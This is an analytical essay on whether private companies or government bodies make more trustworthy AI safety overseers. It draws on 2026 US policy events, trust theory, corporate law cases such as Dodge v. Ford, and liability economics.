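# Trustworthiness of private and public bodies as AI safety overseers

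## Who oversees AI safety, and two assumptions about them

AI safety oversight means checking whether advanced AI systems and their developers' practices are acceptably safe. An overseer is any body that does this, whether or not it has legal power to act on what it finds. Some overseers are part of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others are non-profit organisations, commercial firms or parts of a government. People disagree about which of them should do the job, and much of the disagreement stems from two assumptions, that private companies put profit first and that public bodies put the public first.

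Events in the United States in 2026 cast some doubt on both assumptions. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and by November his administration had not said how it would monitor them (Associated Press, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*). By then, CAISSI, the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models, had stopped publishing its results and had no permanent director.

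In June, public officials told the government's AI-testing unit to halt its public reports, while OpenAI and other companies pressed the administration to preserve the unit's power, the Hindustan Times reported in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A private company was therefore defending a public tester against public officials. Analysts in the same report said companies may worry that national-security officials will judge their models risky and slow their release. A company with that worry has a commercial reason to prefer a civilian tester it already knows, so OpenAI's support for the unit doesn't show that it was acting in the public interest.

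Congress may soon change this arrangement. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan from Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, to require reporting of AI incidents and let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Whether such authority would make AI safer depends partly on what we can expect of the people who would hold it.

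### The kinds of overseer

A developer's own safety team is the overseer closest to the models. It can test them throughout training and see records that outsiders rarely get. The board of directors can, at least on paper, overrule management. Under the September accord, described in Business Standard's *US AI accord*, a committee of independent directors would receive reports from both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator.

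Non-profit evaluators test models from outside. A prominent one, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Commercial auditors and testing firms do comparable work, some of it for governments. In October 2026 the company Scale, in partnership with CAISSI, published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the chemistry-related risks of AI models (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman argue that states should license private verifiers. Government would define the outcomes it wants, competing firms would design and run the tests, and government could revoke the licence of a firm that lost its independence.

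Government testing institutes examine models for dangerous abilities, often before release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looks at cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments, and the five leading American developers had all agreed to give it early access to their models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. These agreements are voluntary. Neither the companies nor the federal government has a legal duty to heed CAISI, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has no direct regulatory powers either.

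Regulators can punish AI developers. The European Commission can fine the makers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. California's attorney general can seek civil penalties from large frontier developers that break SB 53, a state law whose requirements include publishing a transparency report with each new frontier model. US federal testing before release remains voluntary. Trump's executive order of June 2026 lets developers offer the government up to 30 days of early access and expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November would require covered models to undergo a National Security Agency review. The Associated Press draws a contrast with the fuller regulation of cars, where the federal road-safety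 agency runs crash tests, shares the data with the public and sets national standards.

### Four things that "private" and "public" can mean

People may call an overseer private or public based on who owns it, who funds it, what task it has, or what it can compel others to do. Dijkstra and Van der Meer, of Leiden University, use a similar list of legal status, regulatory power, ownership and funding, and they note that these can conflict. Their list omits the task, which Bozeman and Moulton (2011) cover in *Integrative Publicness* by separating the mix of political and economic authority over an organisation from the pursuit of public values. A ministry is under political authority by definition, but one has to check whether it serves public values.

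METR is an independent non-profit, so its ownership is private. Some of its money is public, because its donors include UK AISI and a small part of its funding comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models. Its task is also public in character, since it aims to discover and publish evidence about dangerous capabilities so that the world can avoid catastrophe.

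METR has no power to compel developers. Of the 22 assessments listed in its *Featured Research*, METR marks 19 as partnerships. The other three cover the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR could test without the developers' help because anyone can download their weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). METR was even more constrained in its first trials on GPT-4 and Claude. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an early statement by the organisation, explains that METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. For these reasons, METR declined to call the work an audit.

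A state-owned company is almost the reverse case. The French state owns all of Électricité de France (EDF), which runs the country's nuclear power stations. But EDF gets most of its money from electricity customers, its business is making and selling power, and it has no authority over other firms. A separate nuclear safety authority inspects it and can order it to shut down a reactor. Anyone who prefers to leave safety to "public bodies" has to decide whether EDF counts as one, and on which of the four grounds.

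Ownership does not determine legal power either. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit membership organisation, yet it regulates thousands of American brokerage firms. CAISI, a US government body, regulates nobody. Hadfield and Freedman stress that a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA, and they conclude that private oversight gets its force from the state. That seems right, but it leaves open whether public or private bodies use that power better.

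### The two assumptions, stated exactly

The strong form of the profit assumption is that companies, by their nature, always choose profit when it conflicts with safety. The weak form is that companies sacrifice safety for money more often, on average, than public bodies with the same task, resources, legal powers and exposure to outside scrutiny.

Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, written when the EU's AI Act was still a draft, comes close to the strong form when it says that companies have "every incentive to develop and deploy ever more powerful models with few guardrails". But the strong form requires that companies act on that incentive. The profit assumption also does not cover every private body. METR has no shareholders, so an argument against trusting companies applies to it only with a further premise about donors or about dependence on the companies' goodwill.

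The strong form of the public-good assumption is that government bodies, by nature, always side with the public when public safety conflicts with the interests of their officials, the politicians above them or the industry they oversee. The weak form is that they do so more often than private bodies, on average and other things being equal.

Careful advocates of public oversight tend to base their case on government's authority and means, which doesn't require officials to have better motives than anyone else. Hadfield and Freedman say that decisions about AI risk are choices between values, and that only government answers to the citizens who must live with them. Gottheimer argues, according to MeriTalk, that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. A reader could accept both arguments and still expect a particular agency to fail. Just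 Security's essay is suspicious of companies but also pessimistic about states, arguing that most of them hold back from regulating AI because they fear driving innovation elsewhere.

The strong and weak forms also need different evidence. One company that knowingly gave up profit for safety refutes the strong profit assumption, and one agency that knowingly shielded an industry refutes the strong public-good assumption. A defender of the profit assumption can reply that the company was seeking long-run profit, for instance through its reputation, and sometimes that will be true. But if the defender gives this reply whatever a company does, the assumption no longer predicts anything. Single cases, however many, cannot refute the weak forms, because those are claims about averages. Only a comparison between similar private and public bodies can test them.

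### Externalities and the principal-agent problem

In some trades, the pursuit of profit helps protect other people. A restaurant that poisons its diners soon loses its customers, so its owner has a financial reason to keep the kitchen clean. The danger arises when the harm is an externality, which is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. A householder who burns damp wood saves on heating while the neighbours breathe the smoke, and he has no financial reason to stop. Similarly, a developer that cuts a month of testing can start selling its model a month earlier, but if a criminal then uses the model to attack a hospital's computers, most of the loss falls on the hospital and its patients. The profit assumption is therefore most plausible for severe harms to outsiders, which are a large part of what AI safety is about.

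Externalities can arise without a profit motive. For example, a minister who rushes an approval through before an election benefits politically from the announcement, while others bear the risk.

The principal-agent problem arises when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) that has its own interests and knows more about the work. A motorist can seldom tell whether a car needs the new brakes a mechanic recommends, and the mechanic earns money by fitting them. Every overseer of AI is an agent in this sense, because the public cannot examine a frontier model for itself. The public relies on a government institute through a chain of elected politicians, appointed heads and technical staff, all of whom have their own careers and loyalties. When the overseer is a commercial auditor, the developer often pays for the work, although it is the public that needs the findings.

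Publication eases the problem because it lets the principal check what the agent did. The halt to CAISSI's reports therefore matters even to people who think highly of its staff. The unit kept testing models internally, according to the Hindustan Times, but outsiders lost a way to judge how well it did so.

### The ownership claim and the design claim

The ownership claim is that private or public ownership by itself largely determines how well a body protects safety. The design claim is that the body's incentives, powers, funding and publicity determine this, whoever owns it.

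The ownership claim includes the word "largely", so it could be false even if both weak assumptions are true. Public bodies might do slightly better on average, while the gap between a well-designed agency and a badly designed one is many times as wide. A legislator who could pass only one reform would then do better to improve the design.

If a government acquired METR but left its staff, budget, access to models and freedom to publish unchanged, METR's value as an overseer should change markedly under the ownership claim but hardly at all under the design claim. If METR instead stayed private but began to fund itself with fees from the companies it evaluates, its value should change markedly under the design claim, not the ownership claim.

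In practice, ownership and design tend to be linked. A government that owns an institute usually appoints its head, sets its budget and can tell it to stop publishing. An advocate of the ownership claim may fairly reply that if public ownership reliably brings certain arrangements with it, ownership remains a useful guide, even if the arrangements are what make a body trustworthy. This depends on how reliable the link is, and the examples of METR, EDF and FINRA suggest it is fairly loose. However, as Hadfield and Freedman emphasise, only a state can set rules that bind every developer, even where it leaves the testing to somebody else.

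Scholars of public administration have had an older version of this debate since the 1970s, under the name "publicness". *Resource Publicness Matters in Organizational Perceptions* describes both sides. In the traditional ownership model, public organisations behave differently from private ones because of their legal status. In the dimensional model, which the political scientist Barry Bozeman developed in the 1980s, differences also come from where an organisation gets its funding and how much political control it is under.

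Andrews, Boyne and Walker (2011), in *Dimensions of publicness and organizational performance*, reviewed studies of how publicness affects performance. They argued that its effects should shrink once an organisation's circumstances are taken into account, and that performance depends on management and organisation. The evidence only partly supported them. Publicness did affect efficiency and equity, but the size and even the direction of the effect varied with the characteristics of the studies. This inconsistency gives the ownership claim little support. The review does not establish the design claim either, because publicness covers funding and control as well as ownership, and an efficient or equitable service does not necessarily prevent disasters.

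## What makes an overseer trustworthy

An overseer is trustworthy if it is able and disposed to do the task that people rely on it for. An AI safety overseer has to do its checks well and report its findings honestly to those who need them. Trustworthiness is a property of the overseer, whereas trust is other people's attitude towards it.

People's trust in an institution doesn't always match its trustworthiness. Investors trusted Bernard Madoff, who defrauded them, while some parents mistrusted the MMR vaccine and left their children exposed to measles. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill uses both examples to argue that trust is valuable only when people place it well, trusting the trustworthy and refusing to trust the untrustworthy. To do this, they need evidence about the particular institution, and often about the particular claim it makes.

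### Whom people trust with AI

Opinion surveys show how much people currently trust each kind of body, but they don't supply that evidence. In the United States, trust in both government and companies on AI is low. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that, of 5,119 American adults surveyed in February 2026, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. These figures don't mean that Americans would rather have companies as overseers, because Pew asked about a different task in each case.

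In June, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 American adults whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge the safety of AI models, while the two were in a public dispute over one (*What do Americans from both parties agree on?*, 2026). The government was chosen by 30% and Anthropic by 14%, and more than half of the respondents gave some other answer. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) offered 2,000 American adults a wider choice, which included the US government, a private company and no oversight. The respondents preferred partnerships, either between several countries or between the public and private sectors.

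People can want oversight and still doubt the overseers they have. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in a national poll in September that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted to make the companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in an October AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, but 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI.

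Trust varies even more between countries. In 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. The sample was 28,333 adults in 24 countries, plus two separate American surveys, according to IT-Online. Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* reports a median of 55%, ranging from 22% in Greece to 89% in India. A median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI, 37% the United States and 27% China, according to Pew's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts Americans' trust in their own government at 31%, the lowest of any country in its comparison, against 81% in Singapore.

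These numbers are a poor measure of how well the overseers perform. Germany and Greece are both subject to the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission polices the makers of general-purpose models for both. Yet about two-thirds or more of Germans trust their country to regulate AI, roughly three times the Greek share. Greek ministries may be worse at their part of the job, but the gap probably has more to do with how Greeks feel about their government in general.

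Pew's American figures are the clearest sign that confidence in an overseer depends on more than its performance. Between 2024 and 2026, the share with little or no confidence in government regulation of AI fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and those who lean Republican, and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and those who lean Democratic. During that time, the presidency passed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. Some Democrats may have been reacting to real changes in policy, and the two parties may want different things from regulation. But performance alone cannot explain these opposite shifts, because the government cannot have become both better and worse at the same task.

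O'Neill explains that such surveys are popular anyway because pollsters can measure attitudes just by asking people. Trustworthiness is hard to measure because untrustworthy people and institutions have to hide their untrustworthiness, or nobody would rely on them.

### What trust rests on

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The truster expects the other party to do something important, and accepts the risk whether or not they can monitor or control that party. Mayer and colleagues named three characteristics that make someone seem trustworthy: ability, benevolence and integrity. They were describing one person's trust in another at work, but the characteristics also apply fairly well to institutions.

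Ability is specific to a task, so a team that is excellent at testing whether a model can break into computers may know nothing about biological viruses. Benevolence means wanting to do good to the truster for reasons other than profit. Integrity means keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable, so a firm that always puts profit first lacks integrity even though it is consistent. On this account, the profit assumption, if true, would count directly against companies as overseers.

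The political theorist Russell Hardin (2004), in *Internet Capital*, leaves more room for self-interest by describing trust as "encapsulated interest". I trust you because you want our relationship to continue, which gives you your own reason to take account of my interests. A shopkeeper who depends on regular customers gives honest change partly for this reason. Hardin accepts that moral commitments or character make some people reliable, but he thinks encapsulated interest is far more common.

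Hardin points out that nobody can have ongoing relationships of this kind with vast numbers of people. This limit poses a risk for AI oversight, because most citizens will never deal with a testing institute, while developers deal with it every month. If the institute's staff value any relationship enough to protect it, it may well be the one with the companies whose models they test.

For dealings between strangers, Hardin looks to other devices, such as third-party certification and government enforcement. These can secure good behaviour from people we wouldn't trust in any strong sense. The philosopher Lawrence Becker objected that even encapsulated interest is not really trust, only knowledge of the other party and power over them. Farrell, in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, replies that Becker oversimplifies. The public doesn't have to settle that dispute to choose an overseer, because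 it needs the overseer to do the job, whether or not the public's attitude counts as trust.

### Good intentions, legitimacy and accountability

People often praise an overseer for qualities that are close to trustworthiness but distinct from it, such as good intentions. Mayer and colleagues observe that a well-intentioned person without ability can do significant harm. In safety testing, for example, a sincere but unskilled evaluator may miss a problem, and everyone else then becomes less cautious.

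Another part of trustworthiness is legitimacy, the right to make decisions that bind other people. An elected parliament has the right to decide how much risk a country should accept from AI, even if it understands the technology badly, while a private laboratory doesn't, however brilliant it is. Hadfield and Freedman argue that only government answers to the citizens who live with the risks. This supports government's legitimacy but doesn't show that officials would be good at testing models. The public seems to distinguish legitimacy from competence. In Verasight's survey, 49% wanted the government to have the final say when it disagrees with AI companies about safety, though only 30% trusted it more than Anthropic to judge a model.

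Legitimacy and trust have practical value. Levi (2022) notes in *Trustworthy Government* that governments without public confidence face considerable non-compliance, as they did with Covid safety rules. A regulator that developers and citizens see as partisan might have more trouble enforcing its orders, even if its technical work were excellent.

Accountability means having to answer for one's conduct to someone who can respond to it. O'Neill says it gives institutions an incentive to behave well and gives outsiders evidence about whether to trust them. It can fail to do either. She points to school tests that distort the teaching they are supposed to measure, and to consent forms that protect doctors from liability but that patients can't understand. An AI developer could likewise publish a 300-page safety report and leave most readers no better able to judge the model.

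### The four-part test

Four questions about an overseer draw these ideas together:

- Competence: does it have the skills, tools and access to do the task?
- Motive: do the people who run it want to get the answer right, and to report it even when this costs them something?
- Constraint: what happens to the body, and to the people in it, if it fails?
- Checkability: can outsiders tell whether it did the job well?

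Competence corresponds to what Mayer and colleagues call ability. Motive combines their other two factors, benevolence and integrity, which an outsider can seldom tell apart. Constraint comes from Hardin's stress on interests and O'Neill's point that accountability creates incentives. Checkability covers the evidence that O'Neill wants the public to have. An overseer could be trustworthy without being checkable, just as an honest witness may have no proof, but the public would then have no good reason to rely on that overseer.

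To check an overseer's work, outsiders need enough detail to repeat a test, or at least to see which tests the overseer left out. A body can publish a lot without providing this. According to the Volcker Alliance's *Can Governments Earn Our Trust?*, government agencies tend to disclose what helps them and sometimes release more information than anyone could manage.

How tightly an overseer is constrained depends heavily on whether others can check its work. Suppose an overseer would gain G by wrongly clearing a model and lose L if exposed, and the probability of exposure is p. If it cares only about its own gains and losses, and lying carries no other penalty, it will report honestly when p × L is greater than G. With a gain of $1 million and a loss of $50 million, p must be above 2% for the overseer to report honestly. If nobody can check the work, p is close to zero and even a ruinous penalty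 deters very little.

### Four hard cases

A public institute might have staff devoted to safety but access only to the version of a new model that any customer can use. Its motive is good, but it fails on competence because it can't see how the model behaves without its safeguards or what the developer found in training. If it reports finding no dangerous abilities, the public may be more reassured than it should be. The good motive still helps, because an honest institute will say plainly what it could not test, as METR did when it declined to call its early work on GPT-4 and Claude an audit. Such an institute can be trusted on the public version of the model, but not on the model as a whole.

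Suppose an auditor's staff are highly skilled and care only about money, but one exposed lie would destroy the firm. Mayer and colleagues would say that a client who relies on this penalty is cooperating with the auditor without trusting it. That may be good enough for the public if lies are likely to be exposed. But the penalty applies only to lies, and an auditor can fail the public without lying. It can run the easy tests, word its conclusions vaguely and say nothing about the rest. O'Neill jokes that, for the profession, a good auditor comments only where it has to and is non-committal about everything else, however important.

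If a minister forbids an honest and capable government agency to publish its results, the minister, who sees them, may still have good reason to rely on the agency. The public has much less, because it can't tell the agency from one that found serious problems and hid them. The halt to public reports from the US Commerce Department's testing unit raises this difficulty. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of how a model helped to design a weapon could be dangerous. But an agency can leave out the dangerous details and still publish which models it tested, how it tested them and what it concluded. It could also open its files to legislators or outside experts with security clearances, which would be a version of Hardin's third-party certification.

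The last case is a company that behaves well only while someone is watching. Mayer and colleagues note that strong controls can make a person's behaviour predictable, but that others may be unwilling to depend on that person once the controls are gone. Such a company will publish the safety tests that the law requires and neglect those whose absence outsiders would not notice. Ten years of clean inspections could come from a conscientious company or from one that corrects problems only before each visit. Unannounced inspections and reports from employees could distinguish the two. An agency that works hard only before a legislative hearing would pose the same problem.

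### Whether an overseer needs a good motive

An overseer may not need a good motive, as the case of the self-interested auditor suggests. If the penalty is large enough and exposure likely enough, a selfish overseer gives the same report as a public-spirited one. Everyday life often relies on incentives like these. Tax collection, for example, doesn't depend on every taxpayer being glad to pay. Hardin argues that large societies need government to restrain people from harmful acts because norms and mutual favours can't do it alone.

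The best case for requiring a good motive is that constraints fail where nobody can observe the conduct, as in much of AI testing. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can help make a weapon must decide how many approaches to try, how much skill to put into each, and whether to follow up an odd result. One evaluator might stop after a day and miss a dangerous ability that another finds after a month. If neither had found anything, their reports might look much alike. Rules can require a minimum number of tests, but an evaluator who cares only about the rules will run that number and put less effort into their quality, much as O'Neill's schools taught to the test.

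Penalties also create a regress, because whoever applies them may need watching too. Unless the chain of watchers is endless, it seems that someone at the end has to do the job well unwatched. Courts, legislators and journalists can watch one another in a circle, which weakens this argument, but each still makes many decisions that the others never see.

A defender of constraints can reply that hidden conduct can be exposed. A government could have a second evaluator repeat a sample of the tests, or secretly give an evaluator a model with a known dangerous ability and see whether the evaluator finds it. Both measures make it more likely that lazy or dishonest evaluators will be caught. However, they are expensive, and planted models can only check for dangers that somebody already knows about. Careless testing for a new danger could go undetected until a disaster happens.

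A good motive seems necessary for the work that nobody can observe, which better arrangements can reduce but not eliminate. The motive also has to be the right one. An official who sincerely believes that beating China matters more than a few extra weeks of testing is not corrupt but may, in the terms of Mayer and colleagues, keep faithfully to principles that much of the public doesn't share. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of Americans rated competition with China as highly important, compared with about eight in ten for human control of AI.

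Motive is also the hardest of the four qualities to verify, and it can change when a new director arrives. People have to infer an overseer's motives from visible facts, and ownership is one of the most visible. The ownership claim is strongest here, because if private ownership reliably made motives worse, it would matter most in the work that penalties and publicity can't influence.

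## The argument that firms must put profit before safety

The argument for the profit assumption doesn't need executives to be bad people. It has four steps:

1. Firms maximise profit.
2. Safety costs profit.
3. Most of the harm from an unsafe product falls on people outside the firm.
4. So firms supply too little safety.

"Too little" here means less than would be best for everyone taken together. A firm that skips a $1 million precaution supplies too little safety if the precaution would have prevented $3 million of expected harm. A firm could spend heavily on safety and still supply too little. The conclusion also involves no comparison with governments, so even a sound version of the argument would not establish the weak profit assumption, that companies sacrifice safety more often than similar public bodies do.

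### What company law requires

Many people believe that the law obliges companies to maximise profit. They often cite *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919. By 1916 the Ford Motor Company was making about $60 million a year and held nearly $54 million in cash and bonds. Henry Ford, who controlled the company, wanted to double its factory, build a smelter and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, giving up at least $48 million a year. He also stopped paying special dividends. The Dodge brothers, minority shareholders, sued.

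The court held that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". It said directors may choose how to pursue profit but may not replace it with another goal, such as a general plan to benefit mankind. The court therefore ordered a large dividend. But it let the expansion go ahead, because companies must often plan far ahead and judges are "not business experts".

A developer that delays a model for more testing looks more like Ford building a factory than Ford withholding a dividend. Its directors can say that a disaster would ruin the company, and a court will seldom second-guess them. American lawyers call this deference the business judgment rule, which *The Importance of the Business Judgment Rule* (2017) describes as the most prominent standard by which courts review directors' decisions. Financial History (2022) recounts that courts came to uphold those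 decisions unless a shareholder could rebut the presumption in the directors' favour, and told unhappy shareholders to vote or sell their shares.

Legal scholars still disagree sharply about whether directors must put shareholders' wealth first. Miller (2023) writes that a lawyer would "undoubtedly commit malpractice" by advising that directors of a Delaware company need not always manage it for the stockholders' benefit. Rhee (2023), in *The Neoliberal Corporate Purpose of Dodge v. Ford and Shareholder Primacy*, considers it "mythmaking" to say that shareholder primacy has always been the guiding rule of modern corporate law. In *Dodge v. Ford and the Proper Purpose of a Corporation* (2008), Lynn Stout argues that no modern jurisdiction requires directors to maximise shareholders' wealth, while Jonathan Macey defends doing so as a valid goal and an ethical requirement, even where nobody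 can enforce it. Legal History Blog's *Henderson Everything Old is New Again* (2007) presents a paper in which Todd Henderson takes a middle position. He thinks that maximising shareholders' wealth is a standard of conduct, but that the business judgment rule protects many departures from it.

The scholars are partly answering different questions, since directors can have a duty that courts hardly ever enforce. Enforcement matters more for AI safety. Directors who want to delay a release have little to fear from a court unless they say, as Ford more or less did, that they are acting at the shareholders' expense.

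Ford's announcement may have been good business. In an article also called *Dodge v. Ford*, Mark Roe of Harvard Law School points out that the company had a very profitable monopoly and needed its workers' goodwill to keep it. If Ford had told the court that he was protecting monopoly profits, he would have damaged the brand among workers and car buyers. Executives' statements about their motives are therefore weak evidence for either side of the dispute about AI companies.

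Some companies settle the legal question by becoming public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. OpenAI and Anthropic both use this form. In Delaware, directors must also weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. But only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue to enforce these duties, so a hospital attacked by someone using the company's model can't. The form legally protects directors who want to put safety first but does little to make other directors do so.

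### Friedman and Stout on the purpose of a firm

The economist Milton Friedman, the best-known defender of profit as the purpose of business, was recommending that firms pursue it, not predicting that they would. *A Friedman doctrine* (Friedman, 1970) complained that too many businessmen professed other aims. It argued that an executive is an employee of the owners, who generally want as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". In Friedman's view, an executive who cuts pollution by more than the law requires or the company's interest justifies is spending shareholders' money if profits fall, customers' money if prices rise and workers' money if wages fall. He argued that the executive is in effect levying a tax and deciding how to spend it, which makes him a civil servant whom no political process has chosen.

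Friedman also doubted that executives would spend the money well, because running a company doesn't make them experts on inflation. That objection is weaker for AI safety, since a frontier developer may well know more about the dangers of its own models than any official. He also said companies must compete "without deception or fraud", so a developer that hid a dangerous test result from its customers could not cite him in its defence. And he accepted that people may found a corporation for a charitable purpose, in which case its manager should serve that purpose.

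If executives should not protect outsiders beyond what the law and custom demand, somebody has to write adequate laws. Friedman wanted as little government as possible but conceded that some political decisions are unavoidable. Someone who accepts his argument therefore has a reason to want elected governments to set the rules on severe AI risks. It would be odd to cite him in favour of letting companies decide how much risk the public should bear, because he thought executives had no right to make such choices for others.

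Stout (2013) replies in *The Dumbest Business Idea Ever. The Myth of Maximizing Shareholder Value* that Friedman got the law wrong. Shareholders own shares, not the corporation, which is a legal person and owns itself. Directors are not the shareholders' agents either, because a principal can control an agent, whereas shareholders can only vote on who sits on the board and sue in narrow circumstances. Directors who don't enrich themselves may pursue any lawful aim, including the good of society.

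Stout adds that shareholders don't all want the same thing. Some plan to sell next month, others are saving for retirement, and some would accept lower returns to avoid harming people. Her example is the oil company BP, which she says kept its dividends and share price high for several years by cutting corners on safety. People who owned only BP shares gained, especially if they sold before the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The spill then hurt BP's bondholders, other oil companies in the Gulf of Mexico, and local fishing and tourism. An investor with money in all of these would have preferred a more careful BP. By the same reasoning, a pension fund that owns shares in banks and hospitals as well as in an AI developer should want more caution from the developer than a speculator would.

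This reply shows that firms are allowed to put safety first, but not that they will. Stout herself says that managers choose shareholder primacy, and she accepts that independent boards and pay linked to the share price encourage that choice. In the 1980s, investors also used hostile takeovers to force companies to raise shareholder value, according to Financial History. Friedman expected shareholders to dismiss an executive who gave their profits away. Such pressure is strong when managers can easily lose their jobs and weaker when someone like Henry Ford controls the firm, since nobody could join his board without his favour. Firms therefore have a strong tendency to seek profit, but it varies with who controls them.

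### When safety costs profit and when it pays

Safety work is expensive because testing takes staff and computing power, and a firm earns nothing from a model until it is released. But accidents also cost money, so a firm that cares only about profit will still spend some money on safety.

Customers give developers one incentive to make models safe, though it mostly protects the customers themselves. A business will leave a developer whose model corrupts its accounts, but it has much less reason to leave because the model helped a stranger write a computer virus.

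Concern for reputation and staff can extend that protection to outsiders. In a 2018 talk on who should lead AI governance, the researcher Jade Leung noted that Google, Amazon and Microsoft had responded to protests from the public and their own employees over AI products. Losing users or engineers reduces profit, so even a selfish firm has reason to respond. But the effect varies between firms. An audience member observed that, after Google's engineers objected to selling AI to the government, Google said it would not do so and Microsoft said it would. Leung agreed that some companies don't care about such matters and "can get away with it".

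Fear of regulation is another incentive for safety. Leung mentioned biotechnology firms that had lost profits through blanket bans and export controls, and argued that companies do better to adopt good practices before governments impose bad rules. She gave the example of companies that make DNA to order, which voluntarily began screening orders for customers who might misuse it. A couple of years later, screening became American government policy. However, a firm can also avoid regulation by lobbying politicians, which for some firms will be cheaper than making the product safer.

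Governments also influence how much safety costs firms. In *Preparing for the Improbable*, Dubin and Rothwell (1987) studied the incentives of the electricity companies that run American nuclear plants. A company has reason to install new safety equipment sooner when state regulators let it recover more of the cost from its customers, but it has less reason to avoid an accident when they let it charge customers for the cost of one.

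Safety is therefore most likely to reduce profit when other people can't see whether a firm has been careful. A questioner asked Leung why companies had not fixed racial bias in their algorithms. She wasn't sure, but suggested that the problem is hard to define and measure, which makes it hard for the public to press companies to fix it. The same could be true of a model's ability to help build a weapon, which nobody notices until someone uses that ability.

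### Harm that a firm cannot pay for

If courts made firms pay for all the harm they caused to outsiders, that harm would no longer be an externality. A developer that expected to pay the full cost of any damage would have the right incentive to prevent it, even if it cared only about profit. This works only if the firm has enough money to pay.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses what happens when those who cause harm have too few assets to pay for it. Someone with assets of $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, so the other $70,000 has no influence on how careful they are. In Shavell's model, x is the cost of taking care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as care increases, and L is the harm an accident would do. Society does best when x + p(x) × L is as small as possible. A risk-neutral firm with assets of y, where y is less than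 L, instead minimises x + p(x) × y. Each extra dollar of care saves the firm less than it saves society, so the firm spends too little on care. If its assets are low enough, it takes no care at all.

The firm may also take up activities that it should avoid. Shavell imagines an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage. These problems are not limited to businesses, since a charity with little money would face the same weak penalties, although it might have better motives.

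How strongly liability encourages a firm to take care depends on the legal standard. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law demands. Shavell shows that the negligence rule gives the stronger incentive, because taking proper care frees a firm from liability entirely, while under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely. To apply a negligence rule to AI, though, courts would first have to decide what proper care is, and the science of testing models is still unsettled.

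Compulsory insurance can help if insurers can observe how careful a firm is and charge accordingly. If they can't, a fully insured firm has no financial reason to take care, and the public may be worse off than without the insurance. An insurer could easily confirm that an AI developer had installed a security system, but could much less easily judge how hard its staff had tried to find dangerous abilities. Shavell also considers minimum asset requirements, liability for parent companies, criminal penalties and direct safety regulation. Regulation doesn't depend on a firm being able to pay for the harm it causes, because the firm must take precautions before it starts. But it works only as well as the regulator can design the rules, and a firm that follows them still doesn't bear the cost of the accidents they fail to prevent.

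To encourage private investment in nuclear power, the US Congress left part of the risk of an accident with the public. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the liability of plant owners. According to NRC's *Nuclear Insurance*, a page by the US nuclear regulator, owners buy $500 million of private cover for each site, and a shared pool brings the total to more than $16 billion. After a major accident, the owners of all 95 covered reactors would pay into the pool, at no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that Congress would have to approve any payment above the limit, and that the law does not say where the money would come from. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to the end of 2065, as Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024) reports.

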